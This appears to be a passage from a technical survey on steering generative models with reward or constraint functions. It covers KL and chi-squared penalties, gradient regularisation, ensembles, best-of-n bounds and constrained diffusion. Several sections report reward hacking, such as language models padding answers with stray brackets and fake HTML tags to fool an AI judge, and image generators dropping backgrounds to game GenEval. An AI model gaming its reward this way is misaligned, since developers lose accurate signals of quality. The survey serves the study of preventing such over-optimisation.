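Where KL averages the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) over the steered model's outputs, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(q‖p) = Σ q(x)·( q(x)/p(x) − 1 ).

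If steering makes an output 1,000 times as common, that output enters the KL average as 6.9 and the chi-squared average as 999. The best trade-off changes accordingly. Instead of multiplying each probability by an exponential of the score, it multiplies it by 1 + a·(f(x) − E_p[f]), where a plays the role of α. (This holds as long as no factor is negative. Otherwise some outputs drop out entirely.)

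This matters most for rare outputs with very wrong scores. The exponential tilt raised the probability of output E, a one-in-a-million sample with a score of 15, to 62%. The chi-squared version at a = 1 raises it to about 16 in a million. The chi-squared divergence also detects heavy-tailed exploits that the KL divergence does not. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold cut the KL divergence almost to zero without lowering the score, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100.

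In the four-output model, the chi-squared version at a = 1 gives an average score of 0.84 and an average true value of 0.32. The exponential tilt with the same average score gives an average true value of 0.27. Chi-squared does better here because the overrated output is also the rarest. If D were the good output and C the worthless one, chi-squared would do slightly worse than the exponential tilt, at 0.26 against 0.29, because it penalises rare good outputs as heavily as rare overrated ones.

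Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the score f and the true value v on the base model's outputs, with r above zero, and let σ_f and σ_v be their standard deviations there. Then, for any steered model q that produces only outputs the base model can produce,

( E_q[v] − E_p[v] ) / σ_v ≥ (1/r)·[ ( E_q[f] − E_p[f] ) / σ_f − √( (1 − r²)·χ²(q‖p) ) ].

If the right-hand side is positive, the true value must have risen. In the four-output model, where r is 0.45, the theorem guarantees that the tilted distribution at α = 1 gains at least 0.060, and the actual gain is 0.074. At α = 2 it allows a loss of up to 0.007, almost exactly the loss that occurs. To use the guarantee, developers have to estimate r, which requires someone to judge the true value of a sample of the base model's outputs. These judgements add new information, and they are needed only for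 the outputs that people find easiest to judge.

The experimental evidence for chi-squared over KL in language models is weak. With each penalty at its best strength, the true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. This gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs across five random seeds (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07). Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best strengths by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

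The differences were larger in tasks with many steps, where a small change in each action can lead to a very different situation. In one simulation, a program gave insulin to diabetic patients, and a hand-written reward put too much weight on the cost of the insulin. Penalising changes in the program's individual actions did not improve on the base program's true reward of −72,600. Penalising changes in which situations and actions occurred raised it to −47,600 with chi-squared divergence and −48,900 with KL divergence, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing situations as well as actions, and little from the choice of divergence. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

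### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the penalty for distance altogether. If J(θ) is the generator's average score, their method maximises

J(θ) − γ·‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large where a small change in the generator's parameters would change the score a lot, so training favours flat regions. Computing it takes a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

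The argument assumes that similar answers have similar true quality. If adding a few stray brackets turns a failing answer into a top-scoring one, the score is probably wrong for one of the two. Ackermann and colleagues prove that flat maxima limit this kind of error, but their proof assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, and text has neither. The support for using the method on language models therefore comes mainly from experiments.

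In one experiment, small language models learned school arithmetic. The reward came either from a fixed rule that checked the final answer and its format, or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and graded the solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test set.

| Generator size and source of the reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
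|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, model as judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion, model as judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| 0.5 billion, fixed rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion, fixed rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the generators learned to get undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger one lost almost all its ability to answer correctly. The gradient penalty helped most in these cases. It also helped a little with the fixed rule, where the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty had mainly learned to earn the easy reward for formatting.

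The same work tested resetting the reference model, which means replacing the base model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the generator. Because tilts accumulate, i rounds should in theory match one round with a KL penalty i times weaker. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model, and weakening the fixed penalty did not close the gap. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to long training after the reward has levelled off, when the gradient shrinks and the generator settles in a flatter region. Procedures with the same ideal target can therefore lead to quite different amounts of over-optimisation.

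The paper acknowledges that the method can fail because a maximum can be flat and still wrong. It reports no such maximum, but a reward model that slightly overrates every long answer might create one, since this error would produce no sharp peak for the penalty to avoid. The penalty adds an assumption about the true property, and a steady bias of this kind doesn't violate that assumption.

### Ensembles and pessimism

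An ensemble is a group of constraint functions trained for the same purpose. If its members disagree about an output, at least some of them must be wrong about it, and a cautious rule can lower that output's score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k scores f₁, …, f_k:

- the mean, m = (f₁ + … + f_k)/k;
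- the worst case, which is the lowest of the k scores;
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, m − λ·s², where s² is the variance of the k scores and λ sets the size of the penalty.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models, using the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Half of the experiments also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

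With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation at up to 12,500 samples, while taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A KL penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. This is good evidence that combining a cautious rule with a KL penalty works better than using a KL penalty alone, at least when many of the errors are random.

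In practice, however, reward models often share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. For summaries, all 25 models of the largest size predicted human choices with about 71% accuracy. But when picking the best of 16 outputs, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and overrated one another's top choices. An ensemble drawn from different pretraining runs therefore protected better against over-optimisation than one that varied only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model.

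Neither kind of ensemble eliminated over-optimisation. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for quality, and chatbots overused formulaic layouts. The ensemble members had all learned the same shortcuts, so there was no disagreement for the cautious rules to penalise. Coste and colleagues' stronger result is compatible with this, because they used another network as the ground truth and much of the error came from randomly flipped labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, which can contain systematic biases.

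The free constant for each prompt also causes a problem for the worst-case rule. If one member happens to add 5 to all its scores for a prompt, its score will rarely be the lowest, so it will have almost no effect on the result. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Running several large networks takes a lot of compute, so later work shares parts between them. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small output layers on one shared network and reports less over-optimisation than with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions a comparison in which members with their own small adjustments throughout the network resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in the output layer. This fits the findings on pretraining, because members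 that share most of their features are likely to share most of their mistakes.

### Why averaging exponentials is optimistic

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what single score should enter the tilted distribution when the true score is uncertain. One answer follows from treating the tilt as Bayesian inference, with a judge who accepts an output with probability exp(αf). If f is uncertain, the overall chance of acceptance is the average of exp(αf) over its possible values, which amounts to using the score

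f_opt = (1/α)·ln E[exp(αf)].

An exponential curve bends upwards, so a score that may be 2 higher or 2 lower gains more from the high case than it loses from the low one. f_opt is therefore never below the average score, and uncertainty makes an output more attractive. The same kind of average was the correct rule for scoring unfinished texts earlier, because the tilted model goes on to make the better endings more likely. It isn't justified for averaging over five reward models, because no later step lets the generator choose which of them is right.

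For a cautious score, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who may shift probability towards low values of f, but pays a KL cost for doing so. The result is the same formula with two signs reversed:

f_cautious = −(1/α)·ln E[exp(−αf)].

As α approaches zero, this approaches the mean score, and as α grows, it approaches the worst case. If the possible scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus (α/2) times the variance, which is the third rule of Coste and colleagues with λ = α/2.

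Suppose five reward models agree on A, B and C in the four-output model but score D at 5, 4, 1, 0 and 0. The table shows the result of each rule at α = 1. C's share again equals the average true value.

| Rule | Score used for D | Share of D | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of exponentials | 3.73 | 77% | 10% |
| Mean | 2.00 | 37% | 27% |
| Cautious formula | 0.74 | 14% | 37% |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.20 | 6% | 41% |
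| Worst case | 0.00 | 7% | 40% |

Accounting for uncertainty optimistically is worse here than ignoring it. The variance rule gives D a lower score than any member does, which Hahami and colleagues identify as a fault of the normal approximation when α is large. They still recommend the rule as a default, because five members are too few to estimate the more detailed formula well. The variance estimate is also poor, with a relative error of about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, so it explains what each rule assumes but doesn't show which one works best.

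If all five members had scored D at 2, every row of the table would give the same result as the mean. Disagreement between members can show where the training data don't determine the score, but it can't reveal an error that all members share. New judgements can reveal shared errors, which is an advantage of methods that keep training the constraint on the generator's latest outputs.

### Penalising only the doubtful samples

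A KL penalty on every output also slows down improvements that are real. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, therefore apply it only where the score looks suspicious. Their method trains an image generator on one reward and uses two other reward models as a check, one for looks and one for general human preference:

1. For each picture in a batch, calculate the share of the other pictures that it beats on the main reward.
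2. Subtract the average share that it beats on the two other reward models. A large difference suggests that the main reward overrates the picture.
3. Apply the KL penalty only to the pictures with the largest differences, about 10% of the batch.
4. Replace the reference model with the current generator when the two have moved too far apart, or after a fixed number of steps.

The method also gives more weight to good pictures that differ from the others for the same prompt. The main test used GenEval, which automatically checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. HPSv3 and PickScore, both learned models of human preference, were not used in training.

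| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of unpenalised training while avoiding most of the loss in quality, so it did more than slow the exploitation. Its pictures still scored slightly worse on HPSv3 and PickScore than those of the original generator. A fair part of the improvement also came from the diversity weighting, which is unrelated to uncertainty. The full KL penalty gave the best HPSv3 and PickScore results, but it had only reached 0.81 on GenEval after the same number of steps. If Liang and colleagues are right, continuing training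 to 0.95 might make its pictures deteriorate too.

He and colleagues also report good results on the two checking models, but these are weaker evidence because the method used those models to decide which pictures to penalise. A counting task gives better evidence that selective penalties leave room for useful change. Generators trained on pictures of one to nine objects had to draw ten. The original generator succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a KL penalty of the same weight on every picture raised this to 9%, training with no penalty raised it to 28%, and GARDO raised it to 38%.

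GARDO adds information about the true property, because its checking models learned from people's judgements of pictures and the GenEval check did not. But it can only detect faults that those models recognise. If they also give high scores to oversaturated colours, oversaturated pictures will pass without a penalty.

### Several rewards at once

The checking models could instead become part of the reward. Suppose that a second constraint correctly scores the four outputs 0, 0, 1 and 0. Adding it to the first gives 0, 0, 2 and 2. C and D now tie, so C's share approaches two thirds under strong optimisation instead of zero. Even a perfect second reward therefore only partly fixes the problem if the first keeps its full weight. If the second reward also overrates D, adding it has the same effect as raising α. A weighted sum of rewards is still a single constraint function, and optimisation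 will favour the outputs that the sum overrates.

Liang and colleagues trained image generators on GenEval alone and on GenEval together with HPS, an earlier model of human preference. With GenEval alone, the generator drew the requested objects but simplified the scene and often left out the background. Adding HPS made the scenes richer again. The shortcuts appeared later and were milder, but they could still dominate after long enough training, and Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping. Some of the delay may reflect slower optimisation. When they trained on three equally weighted rewards, the GenEval score reached 0.924, compared with 0.976 after the same number of iterations on GenEval alone.

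Rewards can also conflict. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator using only CLIP as the reward. CLIP is a network that measures how well a picture matches its prompt. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen 7.3%, but two scores for human preference had fallen 2.8% and 4.4%. CLIP predicted people's choices between good pictures only 60% of the time, compared with 88% for the best of the four reward models they tested.

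Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums don't solve the basic problem, because they push every prompt towards the same high target even though some prompts allow much higher scores than others. They write this target as a constant from which the weighted sum is subtracted. The constant is harmless because it doesn't affect the gradient, but nothing in the loss stops training once a prompt has reached its realistic limit. Their method sets a limit by drawing many pictures for each prompt before training and keeping the Pareto front, which is the set of pictures for which no other picture scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the weaker pictures' scores towards this front instead of pushing them up indefinitely.

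This limits the score to values that the generator has already reached, but the same reward models determine which pictures belong to the front, so any fault they share remains. Ba and colleagues therefore add a vision-language model that checks for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, it removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. Once only the more accurate rewards are left, the front can grow during training. People preferred the resulting pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 48% of the pictures improved on the baseline on two rewards together, and only 17% on all four.

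## How close the steered model stays to the base model and the data

Most methods against over-optimisation keep the generator close to the base model. The range of the scores and the constraint strength are enough to calculate in advance how far the tilted distribution q* can move from the base model. Steering can move the generator closer to the data or further from it, depending on what f learned from.

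### A limit from the range of the scores

Suppose every score lies between some lowest value m and m + B. Then Z, the base model's average of exp(αf), is at least exp(αm), while no output's exp(αf(x)) exceeds exp(α(m + B)). Dividing one by the other gives

q*(x)/p(x) ≤ exp(αB).

By the same argument, no output becomes rarer by more than a factor of exp(αB). In the four-output model at α = 1, B is 2, so the limit is 7.39, and D becomes 3.73 times as common. The limit holds even if the scores are wrong. With αB = 2, an output that the base model produces once in a million samples can't rise above 7.4 in a million. With αB = 15, the factor is 3.3 million, so the limit no longer constrains how common that output can become.

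For the KL divergence, start from the average of ln(q*/p) under q*, which is

KL(q*‖p) = α·E_q*[f] − ln Z.

As α grows, E_q*[f] rises at a rate equal to the variance of f under q*, and ln Z rises at the rate E_q*[f]. After cancellation, the divergence grows at the rate α·Var_q*(f). A quantity with range B has a variance of at most B²/4, which it reaches when half the probability sits at each end. Adding up the growth from 0 to α gives

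KL(q*‖p) ≤ α²B²/8.

In the example, the limit at α = 1 is 0.5 nats and the actual divergence is 0.335. At α = 2 the figures are 2 and 1.213, and at α = 5 they are 12.5 and 2.219. The bound is useful for mild constraints and soon becomes too loose for strong ones. (Once αB exceeds 8, the ratio limit gives the smaller figure of αB nats, but that is loose too.)

A classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, so its range is 1. Its logarithm is unbounded below but never exceeds zero, so at α = 1 the formula for the divergence gives KL(q*‖p) ≤ −ln Z. If the classifier's probability averages 0.9 over samples from the base model, the divergence is at most 0.105 nats. Reward models have no built-in range, because their last layer can return any number, so a bound for them requires an assumption about the tails of the scores.

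### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n has a limit that doesn't depend on the scores at all. Rank the base model's outputs by score and give each draw a position u between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best. The positions of ordinary draws are uniform, and the highest of n positions has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence between these two distributions is

∫ n·u^(n−1)·ln( n·u^(n−1) ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

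Gao and colleagues, like many others, used this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-n from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats.

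The formula overstates the divergence because many positions can belong to the same output. It is exact if there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two have the same score, and the distribution of scores has no jumps or gaps (Mroueh 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*). A language model whose texts have a maximum length has finitely many possible outputs, but the formula can still be nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion, that is about 0.002 nats. For a short question such as the riddle about the sponge, the model may give the same answer one time in ten, and the formula can then be several nats too high.

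Mroueh extends the bound to other measures of distance and to scores with ties. The table shows his bounds alongside the actual values for the four-output model. Total variation is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event.

| | KL(best-of-n‖p) | KL(p‖best-of-n) | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, n = 4 | 0.636 | 1.61 | 1.29 | 0.472 |
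| Four-output model, n = 4 | 0.473 | 0.479 | 1.13 | 0.460 |
| Limit, n = 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 499 | 0.992 |

In the four-output model, a tilted distribution with the same average score as best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.424 nats, so the divergence of best-of-4 is about 11% larger than that score requires.

The bottom row shows why a single number can mislead. The total variation of 0.992 means that best-of-1,000 may have almost no overlap with the base model, even though a divergence of 5.91 nats sounds modest. The divergence in the other order can reach 992 nats, because best-of-1,000 makes ordinary outputs with middling scores nearly impossible. Developers usually measure fit to the data in this second order, so even if the base model matched the data perfectly, best-of-1,000 could be 992 nats from the data.

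Smaller values of n may offer a better trade-off between score and closeness to the base model. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n samples outscores a fresh draw from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 4 samples to 1,000 raises that maximum from 80% to 99.9%, while the upper bound on divergence from the base model rises ninefold.

### How much score a given divergence can buy

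The derivation of q* showed that KL(q‖p) − α·E_q[f] is never below −ln Z. Rearranged, this says that for every distribution q and every α,

KL(q‖p) ≥ α·E_q[f] − ln Z.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, named after two mathematicians who studied the probabilities of rare events. It leads directly to a ceiling on the score. Suppose the base model's scores are sub-Gaussian, which means that for some σ and every number t,

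ln E_p[ exp( t·(f − E_p[f]) ) ] ≤ t²σ²/2.

Roughly, the tails are no heavier than those of a normal curve with standard deviation σ. Write G for the gain in average score, E_q[f] − E_p[f]. The Donsker–Varadhan bound then gives KL(q‖p) ≥ tG − t²σ²/2 for every t. The right-hand side is largest at t = G/σ², where it equals G²/(2σ²), so

G ≤ √( 2σ²·KL(q‖p) ).

Mroueh calls this an information-theoretic barrier because no training algorithm can get past it. If the base model's scores are exactly normally distributed, the tilted distribution reaches the ceiling at every α, so the inequality can't be tightened without further assumptions. The inequality also explains much of the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues saw during training, at least as an upper bound.

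Best-of-n sampling comes close to the ceiling on the gain. With normal scores and σ = 1, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24, against a ceiling of 3.44. Scores with a range of B always satisfy the condition with σ = B/2. Scores in the four-output model have a range of 2, so σ is 1 there. At α = 1, the ceiling on that model's gain is 0.82 and the actual gain is 0.62.

Heavier tails loosen the limit. For one family of distributions with tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh adds a term to the limit that is proportional to the divergence itself. With the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues studied, there is no limit.

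These limits apply only to the score, not to the true property. When D was worthless, tilting at α = 2 raised the average score by 1.22, within the ceiling of 1.56, while the average true value fell slightly. Mroueh derives a version for the true reward, which subtracts a term for how much the score overrates outputs far from the base model. This version is still only a ceiling, so a model that has become worse easily satisfies it.

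### When steering brings the model closer to the data

The base model and the data distribution differ, so staying near one doesn't guarantee staying near the other. The effect of a tilt on the second distance follows in two lines. By definition,

ln q*(x) − ln p(x) = αf(x) − ln Z.

Averaging both sides over the data gives

KL(p_d‖q*) = KL(p_d‖p) − ( α·E_{p_d}[f] − ln Z ).

This is a special case of the identity from which Dymetman derives his other results. It requires KL(p_d‖p) to be finite, so the base model must give some probability to everything in the data. The expression in brackets is the likelihood gain, the average increase in the log-probability of real examples. If it is positive, steering has moved the model towards the data by exactly that many nats.

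Hu and colleagues learn f by maximising the average of ln q* over real examples. Since ln p doesn't depend on f, this is the same as maximising the likelihood gain. A constant f gives a gain of zero, so the best f in any family that includes constants has a gain of at least zero. The gain can't exceed KL(p_d‖p), by the Donsker–Varadhan bound with p_d in place of q. It reaches that limit only when αf equals ln(p_d/p) plus a constant, which makes q* the data distribution. Maximum likelihood therefore moves q* closer to the data distribution than p is, and makes the two equal if f is flexible enough.

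Deng and colleagues' learned constraint lowered their text generator's perplexity from 17.57 to about 14.6, a log-likelihood gain of about 0.19 nats per token, or around 7 nats over a 40-token continuation.

A constraint learned for another purpose has no such guarantee. One example uses the earlier data distribution, in which A, B, C and D make up 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%, and tilts the base model with the usual scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2.

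| α | KL(q*‖p) | Likelihood gain | KL(p_d‖q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.093 |
| 0.545 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 1.213 | −0.633 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 2.219 | −4.211 | 4.304 |

These scores happen to point roughly toward the data, and a small tilt closes 94% of the gap between the base model and the data. Beyond α = 1.05, the steered model is further from the data than the base model is. The distance from the base model rises throughout the table, so it can't be used to find the point where more tilting starts to move the model away from the data.

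The likelihood gain changes with α at the rate E_{p_d}[f] − E_q*[f], so strengthening the constraint improves the fit only while real examples score higher on average than steered ones. In the example, the gain peaks when α is 0.545, where both averages equal 0.7. If real examples already score lower on average than the base model's outputs, every positive α makes the fit worse, because the rate can only fall as α grows. This would happen if a toxicity classifier were used to steer a base model that is already politer than its training data, though the developers may still be happy with the result.

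### What finite samples can show

The identity uses averages over whole distributions, which developers can only estimate from samples. The average of f over the data is the easier one to estimate. A network that memorises the training examples can score each of them 100 and everything else zero, which looks like an enormous likelihood gain when the average is taken over those same examples. Testing the network on real examples held out from training reveals the problem, because they score zero.

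Held-out examples don't help estimate ln Z, because Z is an average over the base model's outputs. In the earlier example, the base model produces output E once in a million samples, and f gives it a score of 15. If E never occurs in the data and α = 1, a developer who draws 20,000 samples from the base model will probably see no E, estimate ln Z at 0.684 and report a likelihood gain of 0.016. The true ln Z is 1.659, because E accounts for more than half of Z, so the true gain is −0.959. The steered model produces E 62% of the time and is about eleven times as far from the data as the base model is.

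McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on estimating KL(p_d‖p) from samples without further assumptions. Suppose a method takes N samples from the base model and returns a number that, whatever the distributions are, is no higher than KL(p_d‖p) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then with probability at least 1 − 4δ, that number is at most ln N, even if the method knows p_d perfectly.

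The proof takes any base model p and builds a decoy,

p′ = (1 − 1/N)·p + (1/N)·p_d.

The decoy p′ gives every output at least 1/N of its probability in the data, so KL(p_d‖p′) is at most ln N. Each sample from the decoy comes from p_d with probability 1/N and from p otherwise. For N of 2 or more, the chance that all N samples come from p is at least 1/4. A method that often returned a value above ln N for N samples from p would therefore do so at least a quarter as often for the decoy, where that value would exceed the true divergence.

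With 20,000 samples the limit is 9.9 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Certifying 100 nats would take about 10⁴³ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for a method with N samples from each distribution and also concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the divergence. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a neural estimator of this kind needs far fewer samples.

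The theorem covers models that one can only sample from, such as GANs. It does not apply to language models, whose probabilities can be computed. If r is another language model, the average of ln r(x) − ln p(x) over real texts is also a lower bound on KL(p_d‖p). This bound needs no estimate of Z, because the probabilities of r sum to 1. A developer can therefore show that a language model is far from the data by training another that gives real texts a much higher average log-probability.

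Showing that a model is close to the data is harder. KL(p_d‖p) equals the average of −ln p(x) over the data minus the entropy of the data, so an upper limit on the divergence needs a lower limit on the entropy. McAllester and Stratos prove that a distribution-free lower limit on entropy, computed from how often items repeat in N samples, can hardly exceed 2·ln N plus a few nats. For example, a million texts without a repeat could come from a source with unlimited variety, or from one that picks at random from a fixed stock of 200 trillion texts, whose entropy is only 33 nats. At a perplexity of 14.6, the average of −ln p(x) for a 40-token text is about 107 nats, so a million texts can't rule out a divergence of 74 nats without assumptions about their source. People reasonably make such assumptions, but any assurance that the model is close then depends on them.

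### From the target to the trained generator

The bounds so far apply to q*, but users get outputs from a trained generator π that only approximates q*. Khalifa and colleagues therefore report how far their generators diverge from both the target distribution and the base model. A generator can stay close to the base model simply because it has failed to learn the constraint.

KL divergences don't add up along a route. Suppose an event has a probability of 10% in the data, 1% under q* and one in a million under π. The divergence from the data to q* is 0.14 nats and that from q* to π is 0.08, but from the data to π it is 1.06. Total variation behaves like an ordinary distance:

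TV(p_d, π) ≤ TV(p_d, q*) + TV(q*, π).

Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most √(KL/2), turns this into a bound on quantities that training tries to reduce:

TV(p_d, π) ≤ √( KL(p_d‖q*)/2 ) + √( KL(q*‖π)/2 ).

Total variation is symmetric, so the bound also holds with either KL divergence reversed, and it applies to generators trained with the forward or the reverse KL. In the best row of the table above, KL(p_d‖q*) is 0.0058 nats. If a generator is within 0.02 nats of q*, the probability of any event differs between the data and the generator by at most 15.4 percentage points. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once either divergence reaches 2 nats, which can easily happen for whole texts.

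The second term is often the larger. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, 56% of the generator's texts contained the word "amazing", while every text in the target distribution contains it. The total variation distance between the two is therefore at least 0.44, an error that no improvement in f could have removed.

Changing a frozen generator's input noise removes the error only if the noise distribution is exactly right. Shin and colleagues' method learns that distribution using substitutes for quantities that take too much computation. It replaces the true KL divergence with a penalty on the squared difference between the trained network's output and a fixed formula that would leave the noise distribution unchanged. It also estimates probability ratios with what they call a heuristic surrogate. There is no proven limit on how far the trained noise distribution is from the ideal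 one.

Guided diffusion adds errors from taking a finite number of steps, from the denoising network, and from scoring an average of the possible finished pictures instead of the pictures themselves. Verine and colleagues proved that a low discriminator loss doesn't bound the total error.

### Letting the constraint set its own weight

A developer who wants a particular distance or a particular average has to find the constraint strength that produces it. Dual methods adjust the strength automatically. They give each constraint a weight λ, called a dual variable. The weight rises while the model violates the constraint and falls, but never below zero, while the model more than satisfies it.

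Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, use this to put limits on distance directly. Their model should stay as close as possible to the data distribution p_d and also within set distances of other distributions d₁, …, d_m, such as the pictures of an underrepresented group:

minimise KL(p_d‖π) subject to KL(d_i‖π) ≤ b_i for each i.

With the weights fixed, the sum of the weighted divergences is smallest when π is the mixture

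( p_d + λ₁d₁ + … + λ_m·d_m ) / ( 1 + λ₁ + … + λ_m ).

The method amounts to training on a mixture of datasets in proportions determined by the constraints. Khalafi and colleagues prove that, with the right weights, this mixture is the exact solution. Their proof assumes that some model strictly satisfies every constraint, and this version of the theorem also lets π be any distribution that a diffusion process can represent. For a trained network, they claim the result only up to optimisation and approximation errors.

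Suppose women are the subjects of 7.4% of the biographies in a dataset. A limit of ln 2 on the divergence from the women's biographies raises their share to at least one half, with λ = 0.85. The resulting distribution has a divergence of 0.43 nats from the original data. If the desired distributions don't overlap with the data or with each other, a limit of b_i gives the i-th one a share of exactly exp(−b_i). The assumption fails if two such groups have limits of 0.51 nats, because each would need 60% of the output, which is impossible for any model.

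The same scheme covers fine-tuning, with the pretrained model's outputs as p_d and the new data as d₁. The model moves only as far from its old behaviour as the new data require. Khalafi and colleagues report that, in their experiments, constrained models produced minority classes more often, and fine-tuned models learned new data without losing much of their original ability.

Dual training takes a lot of compute. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* that both the 2024 method and a 2025 successor have to retrain the denoising network after each change in the weights. Stopping the retraining early leaves a network that blends several past targets. Once training ends the weights are fixed, so the sampler can't respond to violations that arise during generation.

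Their own method adjusts the weights while it generates. It trains one network that takes λ as an input and can denoise towards the tilted distribution for any λ. Sampling then runs on a whole batch of outputs at once:

1. Take one denoising step with the current λ.
2. Estimate the finished outputs by Tweedie's formula and average each constraint over the batch.
3. Raise the weight of each constraint that the batch violates on average, lower the others, and repeat.

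Because the batch shares its weights, the constraints hold on average rather than for each output. That can be enough, as a test on a wireless network shows. Users of the network interfere with one another, so no single division of power gives everybody the minimum data rate, but alternating between several divisions can. The new method met the minimum rates better than dual training, which caught up only after an extra stage of training, with more than ten times as many rounds.

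Hadou and colleagues compare their sampler with an ideal one that uses the right λ from the start. If some distribution satisfies all the constraints with some margin and the constraint functions are bounded, the KL divergence between the two samplers is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of denoising steps, plus errors from Tweedie's estimate, the discretised sampling and the network. More steps alone may not remove these errors. The theorem limits the distance to a tilted distribution rather than to data, because the base distribution here is uniform over a bounded region and the network learns from the constraint functions without any real examples.

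*Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) requires the model to fit the data while placing at least a share b of its outputs in an allowed set. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to carry noise to data along smooth paths. The ideal solution divides the data's density by one constant inside the set and by a larger one outside it. Under four assumptions, the paper also bounds the gap between the λ that the trained network leads to and the ideal λ.

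In the ideal solution, a stricter constraint moves the model further from the data. Suppose half of the data lies in the allowed set. If 90% of the outputs must be allowed, the model's divergence from the data, measured as KL(p_d‖π), is 0.51 nats. It rises to 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. At 100% it is infinite, because the model can no longer produce half of the real examples. Measured in the other order, as KL(π‖p_d), the divergence at 100% is only 0.69 nats.

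## What can be guaranteed about the target property

A generator that matches its data perfectly also reproduces the mistakes in the data. If one in ten worked solutions in the dataset is wrong, one in ten of the generator's solutions will be wrong too. To guarantee a lower error rate, a developer has to rely on the constraint function, which may itself be wrong. Several theorems limit the harm its errors can do, but all of them require some information about the true property that the constraint function's score doesn't contain.

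### How steering magnifies a reward model's errors

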